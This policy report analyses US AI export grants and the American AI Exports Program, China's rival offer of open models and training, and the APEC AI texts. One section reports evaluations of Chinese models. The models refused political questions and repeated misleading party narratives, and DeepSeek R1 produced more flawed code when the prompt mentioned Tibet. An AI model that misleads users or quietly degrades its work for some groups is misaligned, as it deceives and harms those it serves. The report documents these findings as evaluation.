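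The department was already answering applicants' questions on 17 July, but it did not announce the project publicly until 12 August, eight days before the deadline.

Money that the State Department announces may not yet have been allocated, as the Pax Silica Fund shows. On 23 March 2026, in Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026), Helberg described a US contribution of $250 million to a group of investors with as much as $1 trillion in assets. Three days later the department announced a Pax Silica Fund of the same size. Lokmat Times reported this as a launch in *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*, but the official statement it quotes says the department "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money.

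Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the available records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also reports that the public listing for the cargo project shows total funding of $0, despite the $50 million on offer. The $20 million for APEC could likewise be planned spending that Congress has not yet appropriated.

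| Program | Funding | Region | Who may receive the money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption | $4 million | Worldwide | US non-profits and companies | Strategies, advice on rules, training, some access to software |
| AI-ACES | $2–5 million | South Asia | US and foreign non-profits, US universities and companies, international organizations, foreign public bodies | American AI for important sectors, training, policy advice |
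| TECHGATE | Up to $25 million | Worldwide, with $12 million for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia | US non-profits and companies | Hardware and software, including AI, with installation and training |
| Edge AI package | Up to $200 million | Indo-Pacific | Mobile operators and phone manufacturers | Distribution of low-cost smartphones |
| Y-AI workshop | Up to $250,000 | Southeast Asia | Non-profits, educational institutions, individuals, international and governmental bodies | One workshop for up to 80 people |
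| Prosperity Stack Fellowship | Not given | South Korea | Not given | Training and mentoring for up to 20 startup teams |
| Pax Silica AI Assistance Project | Up to $50 million | Panama first, then other partners | US non-profits, universities and companies | A platform for checking and clearing cargo |

### Who receives the money

The grants usually go directly to a consulting firm, a non-profit or a university, which pays its own staff, hires experts and may pass part of the money to local partners. Fueling AI, TECHGATE and the Pax Silica project accept only American applicants. A foreign public body could apply for AI-ACES, but it would compete with professional contractors for a single award.

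Fueling AI does not require a minimum share of its funding to reach the partner country. A recipient that has never negotiated an overhead rate with the government may ask for 15 percent on top of most direct costs, which could take up to about $520,000 of the $4 million. American salaries and travel would take more. This spending may be necessary, since the program mainly provides expertise, but a partner government should not expect to receive $4 million worth of AI.

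Some of this funding is close to tied aid, which must be spent on goods or services from the donor country. AI-ACES is the clearest case, because the recipient has to choose American AI. TECHGATE also allows other trusted suppliers and open-source software. Under Fueling AI, the partner government doesn't have to buy anything, although the bureau hopes it will.

Conflicts of interest are a related problem. The TECHGATE organization may not sell its own products through the program without written permission. Fueling AI has no such ban, and the bureau encourages applicants to form partnerships that include AI companies. A company could therefore help advise a government on its AI rules and later sell to it. Federal grant rules require recipients to disclose possible conflicts to the US government, but that may not help the ministry receiving the advice.

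The State Department keeps close control over the spending. Most of these awards are cooperative agreements, in which the department is substantially involved in the work. Under Fueling AI, the recipient needs approval for every withdrawal and must explain the work or costs behind it. The department can also end the award at its own convenience, including when it decides the project no longer serves the national interest. A partner government that plans around the project has no control over that decision.

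### Which accounts the grants draw on

Economic Support Funds from the 2024 or 2025 financial year pay for Fueling AI, AI-ACES and just over half of TECHGATE. Congress provides these funds for economic assistance that serves US foreign policy. Fueling AI uses 2024 money, which Congress approved while Biden was president, so a new administration can repurpose funds approved under its predecessor. The rest of TECHGATE's money comes from a regional account for Europe and Central Asia. The Pax Silica project uses technology security money from the 2022 CHIPS Act, a law to support the semiconductor industry.

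The $20 million fund, which the United States announced in 2025, most likely also draws on Economic Support Funds. This is an inference from the State Department's other AI adoption grants from that period, which used that account.

The APEC money could also come from a newer account, the National Security Investment Program. In July 2026 the Bureau of African Affairs offered up to $500 million from the program's 2026 funds. The bureau must commit that money by 30 September 2027, according to the State Department's *Annual Program Statement* (2026). If the APEC money came from the same account and year, officials could still have almost ten months to choose recipients.

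### Awards since the deadlines

TECHGATE is the only one of these programs with a publicly known recipient. That recipient, Cadmus, announced its award about five months after the State Department had expected to make one, so other awards may also come late.

Fueling AI should have a recipient by now. The bureau planned to start the project in May 2026 and promised to notify unsuccessful applicants by 10 July, 60 days after the deadline. AI-ACES was due to start on 30 September. No award has been publicly announced for either program, or for Y-AI, the Seoul fellowship, TechLeaders or the Edge AI package.

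The Pax Silica project also had a planned start date of 30 September. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify a recipient, a commitment of money or the start of work, though it warned that this does not prove there was no award. Two days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including APEC members Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, had signed a declaration proposing five Pax Silica working groups, one of them on the adoption of advanced AI. The declaration does not specify how the governments will pay for this work.

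## The American AI Exports Program

State Department grants prepare foreign governments to buy American AI. The Department of Commerce runs the American AI Exports Program, which organizes the companies that want to sell it to them. Commerce approves groups of American firms, has US officials promote their products abroad, and gives the groups priority when they apply for export licenses and government loans.

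No document places the $20 million fund inside the program. The two clearly serve the same policy, however, and Washington created both in 2025.

### The Action Plan and the executive order

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed Executive Order 14320. The plan's passage on exports, quoted in the think tank IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, calls on Commerce to collect proposals from industry for "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications. It also calls on other parts of the government to help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" once Commerce has chosen the packages.

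The order turns this passage into instructions. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets two goals: to extend American leadership in AI, and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI "developed by our adversaries". It does not name China or APEC. Every package must contain five layers:

- computer hardware built for AI, together with data center storage, cloud services and networking
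- data pipelines and labeling systems, which collect and prepare the data that a model uses
- AI models and systems
- measures to keep the models and systems secure
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare, farming or software engineering

Applicants must also name the countries or regions they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help they want.

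Commerce chooses the packages, but the order also gives the Secretary of State several jobs, including helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation regulatory, data, and infrastructure environments" that suit American AI. An adoption fund for APEC economies would fit that job well, which may be why a State Department official, rather than one from Commerce, announced the money.

### Who may apply

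The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, set out the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A pre-set consortium is a standing team of companies with a complete package to offer, and it can apply without having a buyer.

Each consortium has a lead company, the "anchor member", which must be American and have experience selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. In each layer, the company that supplies the most by value must belong to the consortium. A consortium may have any number of members, and a company may join several consortia.

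The rules on where the technology comes from differ by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package meets its requirement if at least 51 percent of the value is American, though it can accept less. For models, Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights. An open-weight model from another country can still qualify if an American company installs, adapts, secures and supports it.

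Chinese companies cannot take part. The ban covers members, subcontractors and local partners from any "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. It also covers open-weight models that Chinese companies developed. Chinese hardware components seem to be allowed, because applicants only have to disclose them.

A foreign company can take the leading role in hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country. Commerce calls such a company a "National Champion Enterprise". A South Korean developer could therefore supply a closed model for a package sold in South Korea, but not for one sold in Vietnam. This limits what the program offers to allies with their own AI industries.

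Commerce planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. It consults the departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. Commerce does not use a points system or limit the number of packages it selects, so it accepts any package it finds to be in the national interest. Applicants have a stronger case if their target market already has demand, and if US officials could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern.

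### How Washington can finance a package

The order directs agencies to use their existing financial tools to support the chosen packages. It provides no new money, and all of its provisions depend on what Congress appropriates.

| Agency | Tools | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | Direct loans, loan guarantees | Lend to a foreign buyer of American equipment, or guarantee a private bank's loan |
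| International Development Finance Corporation | Equity investment, co-financing, political risk insurance, credit guarantees | Invest in a data center, or insure its owners against seizure by a government |
| Trade and Development Agency | Technical assistance, feasibility studies | Pay for a study of whether a project would work and what it would cost |
| State Department | Diplomatic support, help with rules and data | Introduce sellers to ministries and press for lighter regulation |

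A group of senior officials under the Secretary of State, the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, coordinates this support.

Most of the large sums are loans, guarantees or investments, so the customer eventually pays. A ministry that borrows from the Export-Import Bank to buy servers, for example, has to repay the loan. Funding for feasibility studies comes closest to a grant, but it usually produces a report rather than a working system.

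Commerce's approval, which it calls designation, makes a package eligible for priority treatment but does not guarantee a loan, an export license or a sale. Each lending agency still applies its own rules on risk.

### From a proposal to a running service

Suppose Thailand's health ministry wants software that summarizes patients' records in Thai. An American package might reach its hospitals like this:

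1. An American cloud company forms a consortium with a chipmaker, a data company, a model developer, a security firm and a maker of hospital software. It applies to Commerce with Southeast Asia as its target market.
2. Commerce approves the package and adds it to what Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls the "menu" for foreign buyers. American diplomats and trade officials can now present it to the ministry.
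3. The ministry decides whether it wants the system. It may lack the staff to judge the offer, or its records may be on paper or in formats that the software cannot read.
4. The ministry finds the money in its own budget or asks for a loan. The Export-Import Bank could refuse, or Thailand's finance ministry could object to more foreign debt.
5. The ministry buys the system under Thai procurement law. It may have to hold an open tender, in which a Chinese or Thai company could offer a lower price.
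6. The consortium obtains any export licenses it needs for the chips. Washington can refuse a license or attach conditions that the ministry does not want.
7. Engineers install the system, connect it to hospital records and test it in Thai. Privacy rules may prevent the records from leaving the country, and health regulators may want evidence that the summaries are accurate.
8. Doctors start to use it, and the ministry pays for computing, support and updates every year.

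Licenses became a more serious obstacle in November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil or to the APEC members Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, believes that chips sent to these five countries are more likely than usual to be diverted to other countries.

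The rule exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, provided they meet reporting requirements. If the Thai ministry rents computing power from an American cloud company's data center in Bangkok, the company can import the chips without a license under this rule. If the ministry wants the same chips in its own data center, the seller has to apply for a license. The consortium would get priority in the review, but renting is easier for the ministry.

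A small adoption grant could help most at step 3. It could pay to train the officials who will judge the offer, organize one hospital's records, and run a short trial. If the trial went well, the ministry would know what to ask for and could make a better case to its finance ministry. A grant could also help at step 7, by paying for tests in Thai or for advice on privacy rules. It could do very little about the license or the loan.

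Such a grant would also help the sellers. Commerce lets applicants submit letters of intent from buyers, descriptions of local partners and plans for training, all of which a grant-funded trial could produce. A company can use the program's second route, for "on-demand" consortia, only if it has found a specific deal, and a ministry with a successful trial would be a good prospect.

### Kratsios's offer in Incheon

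Kratsios presented the program to APEC ministers two weeks after Trump signed the order. He told them that Commerce would have American AI "packaged for each customer nation's convenience", and that he hoped AI would be "a powerful tool for bilateral diplomacy". In other words, he wanted separate deals with individual governments, even though he was speaking at an APEC event.

In the harshest part of the speech, Kratsios said that economies that copied European regulation would be "inevitably left behind". He also argued that overregulation encourages centralization and censorship, but gave no example of a European rule that had done this. He did not address why a government might regulate AI in hospitals or schools.

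The promises to buyers were more conciliatory. Kratsios said the United States wanted its partners to have:

- AI sovereignty, or control over the AI that their countries depend on
- privacy for their data
- systems adapted to their own technical needs

He accepted that governments and large national companies hold sensitive data and "cannot always employ a closed proprietary model". He pointed them to American open-weight models, which a ministry can run on its own machines without sending data to the developer. He said Washington was taking steps to support the companies that make them.

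*European Model Is One of Fear and Overregulation*, in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, made the offer sound firmer than it was, with a subheading about "guaranteeing" open source, sovereignty and privacy for all. In the prepared text, Kratsios said only that the administration was "committed to finding a way" for private companies to meet each country's needs. He did not say what would happen if a company's terms fell short.

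He also offered American law as a safeguard, citing property rights and "endless lawsuits". A foreign ministry can sue an American supplier, and US courts are independent enough to give that right some value. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. The ministry could avoid most of this risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines instead of renting an American cloud service.

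### The deals with Japan and South Korea

Within three months of the speech, the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan in Tokyo on 28 October 2025 and another with South Korea the next day, during the APEC meetings in Gyeongju. Japan and South Korea also take part in Pax Silica.

The South Korean deal is a memorandum of understanding covering AI, space, mobile networks, biotechnology and quantum research. IANS's *US-South Korea Tech Deal* (2025) quotes two of its AI commitments, to develop "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to promote "the export of trusted AI technology stacks". The first is close to what Kratsios had asked for in Incheon. The second makes South Korea a partner in selling AI to other countries as well as a possible customer.

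Neither commitment obliges South Korea to buy anything. The South Korean government also had its own plans. President Lee Jae Myung wanted to make the country an AI hub and had discussed partnerships with OpenAI's chief executive earlier that month. Ha Jung-woo, Lee's senior secretary for AI policy, described the deal as putting "trust over control", which seems quite different from the choice Kratsios had presented in August.

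### Where the program stands

Commerce started the program on time but took another year to approve its first packages. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the launch to 21 October 2025, the last day the order allowed. Commerce first asked industry for comments, then extended the deadline in November because companies had asked for more time, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. Companies could not apply until 1 April 2026.

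The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, said this was three times what the department had expected. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that officials worried that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the growing workload.

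By its own timetable, Commerce should have decided on the last complete applications by about 20 September. It did not name the first 33 packages until 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). These make up about two in five of the applications, and Commerce may approve more because it has set no limit.

Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on American cloud infrastructure and includes AI agents that can use Salesforce's models or other companies'. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. With that many foreign customers, it can probably sell abroad without the US government's help, though the program might help it reach new ministries.

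Applications for on-demand consortia were due to open on 30 November. These consortia need to supply only the layers a particular deal requires, so a small maker of farming or hospital software could take part without finding partners for the other four layers. This route may be more useful for most APEC economies, because a ministry is more likely to need one application than a complete set of chips, models and software.

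Commerce now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, in which SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The same term appears in the November chip rule and in the name of the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), which Commerce describes as the main gateway for exporting this technology. The products are still AI systems of the kind that the 2025 order describes. Later records of the $20 million fund may appear under either name.

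Neither Stan's report nor the program's pages give a total for loans, guarantees or signed contracts, and neither mentions a deal in Asia. As of early December, the first packages are less than three weeks old, so there has been little time for one. But companies may have been negotiating with Asian buyers before the packages appeared, and a contract could exist that Commerce has not announced.

Two much larger figures are easy to mistake for the program's results. In October, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that American companies had won $383 billion in deals with government support since January 2025, a total that covers all kinds of exports. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a late-November agreement between the two governments to permit exports of "tens of billions of dollars" in advanced chips. Even at $20 billion,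 the lowest reading of that phrase, the Qatar deal would be a thousand times the size of the APEC fund.

### The case for the program

Supporters' first argument is about market share: a country that has installed one company's chips and trained its staff on that company's software will find it expensive to switch. Kratsios made this argument to buyers in Incheon, telling them they would want American infrastructure "already in place" when the next breakthroughs came. The same argument gives American companies a reason to install their systems before competitors do. Commerce Under Secretary William Kimmitt also said, in the International Trade Administration's announcement of the call for proposals, that the program would "support high-value U.S. jobs".

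Standards are a second reason, since the order aims to have American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide along with the technology. If hospitals in several countries used the same American security standards and data formats, other American products would work there with little adjustment. This benefit depends on countries using the American technology, because a country that signs a memorandum but buys its systems elsewhere will probably end up with the other supplier's standards.

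The security argument is that AI will handle government records, power grids and communications, so it matters who supplies and maintains it. The US government does not want China to have the access that suppliers and maintainers get in partner countries. The program's rules fit this aim fairly well, because they exclude Chinese companies from every consortium and require each package to include security measures. But they cannot protect a buyer from a careless American supplier, and the buyer must be willing to trust the United States.

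### Objections and replies

Buyers have reason to worry about dependence. A government that bought all five layers from American companies would rely on them for updates and repairs and be subject to their prices. It might also need Washington's permission to import replacement chips. Kratsios replied that partners could have sovereignty, customized systems and open-weight models. The program's rules partly support him, since customers can buy just some of the layers and local companies can install and maintain them.

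Open-weight models protect buyers best, because the buyer keeps a working copy even if the supplier withdraws. But running the model still requires chips, and in four Southeast Asian economies it is now easier to import them for an American company's data center than for a government's own. This weakens the promise of sovereignty in the places where the US government most wants to compete with China.

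Changing export controls make it hard for buyers to plan. The Biden administration wrote an "AI Diffusion Rule" to limit exports of advanced chips to much of the world. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which no one had enforced, but did not formally do so until November 2026, in a document that also introduced new license requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported these requirements on 16 November, the day Commerce named its 33 export packages. A Malaysian company that had planned a data center in October now needed its supplier to get a license.

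The administration replies that it has to keep advanced chips from China. The rule also restricts remote access to American computing power, which a Chinese company could otherwise rent in a third country (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). This concern is serious, and the exception for American companies will allow many data centers to go ahead. But the exception gives buyers little certainty, because Commerce can add more countries to the list and has threatened import restrictions and further license requirements against governments that tolerate evasion.

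Another criticism is that the program helps large companies make sales they would have made anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use it as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. On this view, the program should concentrate on countries where American companies would otherwise lose or not bid. These are more likely to be poorer APEC members such as Papua New Guinea than Japan or Singapore.

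The criticism has some force because the companies involved include Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already among the best known in AI. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to give more than two dozen companies that status to help them sell abroad. The label is also confusing, since Commerce uses "National Champion Enterprises" to mean foreign companies.

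Defenders can answer that approval comes with no subsidy, that loans have to be repaid, and that small companies can join a consortium or apply for a single deal. The order also involves the Small Business Administration in encouraging investment in smaller AI companies. These are fair points about money, but the program also provides officials' time, which is scarce. If Commerce and the State Department have too few people to promote 33 packages equally, the companies that foreign ministers already know will probably get most of the meetings.

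## China's offer and what both governments agreed in APEC

The American AI Exports Program excludes Chinese companies from its packages, but they can still compete for the same customers. A ministry in Jakarta or Lima can download a Chinese model for free, rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company and send its staff on courses that Beijing pays for. The $20 million fund is meant to counter this offer.

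Despite their rivalry, the United States and China have agreed on AI inside APEC, where both endorsed the APEC AI Initiative in 2025 and the Shenzhen Outlook in 2026.

### Free models, and what they run on

Open-weight models are probably the most attractive part of China's offer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of them, often under licenses that let anyone adapt them and use them commercially. Thailand's health ministry could download one and train it further on Thai medical text. It would pay no subscription and have as much control over its data as it would with an American open-weight model.

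The ministry also has to pay for electricity, engineers and chips, and November's license rule would apply if it wanted advanced American chips. It could avoid that problem by running the Chinese model in an American company's data center. Amazon and Microsoft offer DeepSeek models on their cloud services, so American companies can earn money from Chinese models, although Commerce will not accept those models in an export package.

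Chinese models are already popular. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model hundreds of times, or download it once and serve millions of people. Singapore's national AI program has built a version of its SEA-LION model on one of Alibaba's models.

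China's cloud and telecoms companies also provide infrastructure. Alibaba has data centers in several Southeast Asian members of APEC, and Huawei sells network equipment and cloud services in Southeast Asia and Latin America. A phone company that already uses Huawei equipment knows Huawei and its engineers, so it can easily start buying AI services from Huawei too. The US government wants American companies to gain the same advantage by becoming early suppliers.

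### China's own $20 million

According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Xi Jinping announced in Shenzhen that China will provide $20 million to support APEC cooperation and set up institutions for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small business. The sum is the same as the American fund's, which may be a coincidence, since $20 million is a common size for a diplomatic pledge.

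The American money is for the adoption of American AI, while the Chinese money is for APEC cooperation in general, and Xi did not set aside a fixed share for AI. The Chinese sum could still be large by APEC's standards, since a payment of $20 million into the common accounts would more than double China's listed voluntary contributions since 1997. If Beijing spends the money on its own institutions instead, it will have as much control over the projects as Washington has over self-funded ones.

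The institutions may matter more than the money, because a permanent body can run courses and bring officials together every year. *Xi's APEC speech inspires optimism for new chapter in Asia-Pacific prosperity* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes Vitaly Mankevich calling the plan a key step in creating new sources of growth. Chinese state media had good reason to choose favorable reactions, and the institutions have no record to judge yet.

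Training was part of China's AI diplomacy well before Shenzhen. In 2024 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, which the assembly adopted without a vote. China then promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Like the State Department's training grants, these give officials useful instruction and introduce them to the host country's products.

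### A world body for AI

At the 2025 leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to develop rules for AI and deepen international cooperation. According to TechInformed, China was considering Shanghai for its headquarters, and Xi wanted countries to treat AI as a "public good for the international community".

The idea appeals to governments with little influence over AI. A small economy cannot shape the policies of American or Chinese developers by itself, but it could vote or at least speak in an international organization. A headquarters in Shanghai would also give China influence over the organization's staff and agenda, which is reason enough for the US government to object.

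APEC did not adopt the proposal. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada judged in *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific* that members "didn't appear to bite", though they were receptive to the separate APEC AI Initiative. South Korea, that year's host, had made AI a central theme. Members could support its initiative without joining a new organization or choosing between Washington and Beijing.

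### Testing the censorship charge

The State Department's main argument against Chinese AI is that it "promotes CCP [Chinese Communist Party] propaganda and censorship". Tests largely support this claim on Chinese politics, but they give much less reason to reject Chinese models for every purpose.

Chinese law explains part of the problem. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that the state considers subversive. They can comply in two ways:

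- **Filtering the service.** Software around the model blocks a question or deletes an answer. This filter does not come with the downloaded weights.
- **Training the model.** The developer teaches the model to refuse a subject or repeat the official position. This behavior is in the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes.

The rules do not apply to services outside mainland China, but if a developer trains one model for all its markets, users elsewhere will get the same trained behavior.

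In a study published in early 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 percent. Training on Chinese text that censors have already cleaned is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared when the researchers asked in English. Some of the models were old by the time the study came out, and current ones may behave differently.

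The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives. CAISI is not a neutral judge of American companies' competitors, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the American AI Exports Program, but Pan and Xu have no such conflict of interest.

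CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the party narratives came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines keeps its data away from the developer but does not remove the censorship.

Retraining can remove much of a model's censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 subjects that Chinese censors restrict. The new version, R1 1776, answered questions that the original had avoided and did about as well in mathematics and reasoning. Few ministries could retrain a model themselves. The rest could download one that a company has retrained, but they would then have to trust that company's choices as well.

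The censorship would matter a great deal in a school tutor or a service that answers citizens' questions about foreign affairs, but little in a hospital system that summarizes patient records. However, politically sensitive subjects may also affect R1's technical work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested how well R1 wrote computer code, again using the downloaded model. It found serious flaws in 19 percent of the code under ordinary conditions, and in about 27 percent when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of the model's training. A buyer could not have found the problem by asking the model about politics.

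China's public reply has mostly been about discrimination. When Australia and South Korea, both APEC members, restricted DeepSeek on government devices in February 2025, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to politicizing trade and technology. In Shenzhen, Xi (2026) called for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting*. China can fairly ask governments to judge products by the same standards, but neither statement addresses the test results, which compare Chinese and American models on the same questions.

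A Chinese official could also point out that Washington tries to shape what models say. On the day Trump signed the export order, he signed another requiring federal agencies to buy only models free of what it calls ideological bias. The American order is much narrower, because it covers only government purchases and companies can still sell other models to the public. Still, a foreign ministry might reasonably want to test American models on its own country's politics before buying one.

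### The APEC AI Initiative

The APEC AI Initiative runs from 2026 to 2030 and is the fullest statement on AI that both governments have endorsed in the forum. APEC lists three objectives:

- economic growth through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all"
- wider participation in AI, through cooperation and training
- more development and adoption of AI, supported by energy, efficient technology and investment in infrastructure

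Twelve actions follow, in three groups. The first group is about policy. Members may review how ready they are for AI, exchange information on what has worked, and look for cross-border partnerships between governments and companies, especially for small businesses.

The second and largest group is about skills. The leaders encouraged training for officials, businesses, workers and the general public, and projects that use local knowledge, culture and languages. They also acknowledged South Korea's decision to set up a large Asia-Pacific AI Center, which South Korea will fund and run independently.

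The last group covers data centers, communications networks and electricity. The leaders relied mainly on private investment for these and promised no public money.

Almost every action begins with a verb such as "encourage", "promote", "support" or "explore". No member has to train a set number of officials, open its market or approve a data center. The leaders also acknowledged "different approaches to their respective AI policies", so a member can regulate AI heavily, lightly or not at all without contradicting the text.

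The only regular duty is reporting. Two APEC groups, one for the digital economy and one for telecommunications, review progress together each year, and the results go to senior officials. A final review follows in 2030, when Singapore hosts APEC. The reviews would be more useful if members reported how many public AI systems are in operation and what they cost, but the text also allows members to list only workshops.

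The $20 million fund fits easily within the initiative. Training officials to use American software would count as public sector capacity building, and paying for a trial in a ministry would support the use of AI in public services. Chinese training on Chinese software would fit equally well. In the passage on South Korea's center, the leaders also acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", a phrase broad enough to cover the American and Chinese programs.

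### Chengdu, July 2026

China had its first chance to lead APEC's work on AI in July, when the digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu. APEC's headline, "Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific", suggests that the ministers still had differences. That month, a High-Level Forum on AI also issued a statement on promoting AI development in the region (APEC, 2026).

The Chengdu Statement from the July meetings addresses open-source AI and security. Despite their public quarrel, the two governments share some interest in promoting open source. China's developers benefit when governments accept freely available models, and the Trump administration promotes American open-weight models. The governments can agree on the word "security" more easily than on how to apply it. To American officials it includes keeping Chinese suppliers out of government systems, while a Chinese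 official could use it to argue against depending on a foreign cloud company.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin attended the two-day leaders' meeting in Shenzhen and appeared in a group photograph of 21 leaders, according to ABC News' *Trump Asia trip live updates* (2026).

Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, raised expectations two days before the summit closed and a day after Washington issued its new chip rule. In AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), he reported an "important consensus" on AI. He said members had discussed its safe deployment and responsible use and, for the first time, the role of data in its growth. Chen had an interest in presenting China's year as a success.

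The final text shows little consensus on AI. The Chinese version of the Shenzhen Outlook, given in *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望 建设亚太共同体，促进共同繁荣* (卢, 2026), mentions AI by name three times in its main sections. One mention is in a warning about malicious use of AI, data leaks and online fraud. The other two are in the titles of the APEC AI Initiative and the ministers' meeting. Elsewhere the leaders used the broader phrase "digital and emerging technologies", perhaps because it was easier to agree on.

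Under that phrase they made several general commitments that apply to AI:

- to use the technologies to improve public services, including healthcare
- to favor approaches led by markets and driven by innovation
- to put people at the center of innovation and use the technologies responsibly
- to give small businesses digital tools that they can actually use
- to keep investing in infrastructure and making use of data
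- to cooperate on data flows across borders, data protection and privacy

They also backed reliable and affordable energy for digital technology, which matters for data centers, and stressed respect for intellectual property. In a passage on the oceans, they supported using science and technology to fight illegal fishing. American companies that sell vessel-tracking software can cite this as another APEC text.

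The leaders did not mention open-source AI in their passages on technology, and they did not create a world body for AI. They adopted a separate statement on jobs, the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, which Xinhua (2026) released the next day. Its title again does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi were less careful in their speeches. Trump told the other leaders that "super intelligence" was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He promised to oppose strict regulation but did not name a rule he wanted to remove. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026), he also said the United States was negotiating many trade agreements and expected to sign some with APEC members soon.

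Xi described the digital economy and AI as "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He urged members to use AI to upgrade their industries and to let data move more easily across borders. His request on data was close to what American cloud companies have asked of governments for years. China's own restrictions on sending data abroad make it harder to know how freely he would let data move.

### Why Washington can endorse the texts

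Mace has said that the United States and China showed "some convergence" on AI, and the APEC texts support that modest description. Both governments want more people to use AI, more data centers and better-trained officials, and neither wants APEC to tell it how to regulate. They disagree mainly over whose products people should use, which the texts do not address.

The same wording can therefore serve both governments. These are plausible readings, not official ones:

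| Agreed in APEC | How Washington could use it | How Beijing could use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Accessible" AI | Cloud credits and training on American software | Free open-weight models |
| "Secure" AI | American suppliers in place of Chinese ones | Systems that do not depend on an American cloud |
| Market-led approaches | Lighter regulation | Equal treatment for Chinese companies |
| Local languages and culture | American models adapted to each customer | Chinese models that local developers retrain |
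| Other economies' "initiatives and efforts" | The $20 million fund | Xi's new cooperation institutions |

Washington gives up little by endorsing the texts, which are not binding, do not affect American export controls, and do not require the United States to treat Chinese AI as equal to its own. Refusing would have done Washington more harm. In Gyeongju, it would have embarrassed South Korea, an ally that had just signed a technology deal with the United States. In Shenzhen, it would have let China present the United States as the one member opposed to cooperation.

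Washington promotes American products in talks with individual governments rather than through APEC. During Trump's visit to Manila just before the summit, the White House announced more than $17 billion in deals and investments for American companies. Most of that was a $12 billion aircraft purchase, so the total is weak evidence of demand for AI. The administration prefers bilateral talks because a single government can sign a contract, which APEC cannot do.

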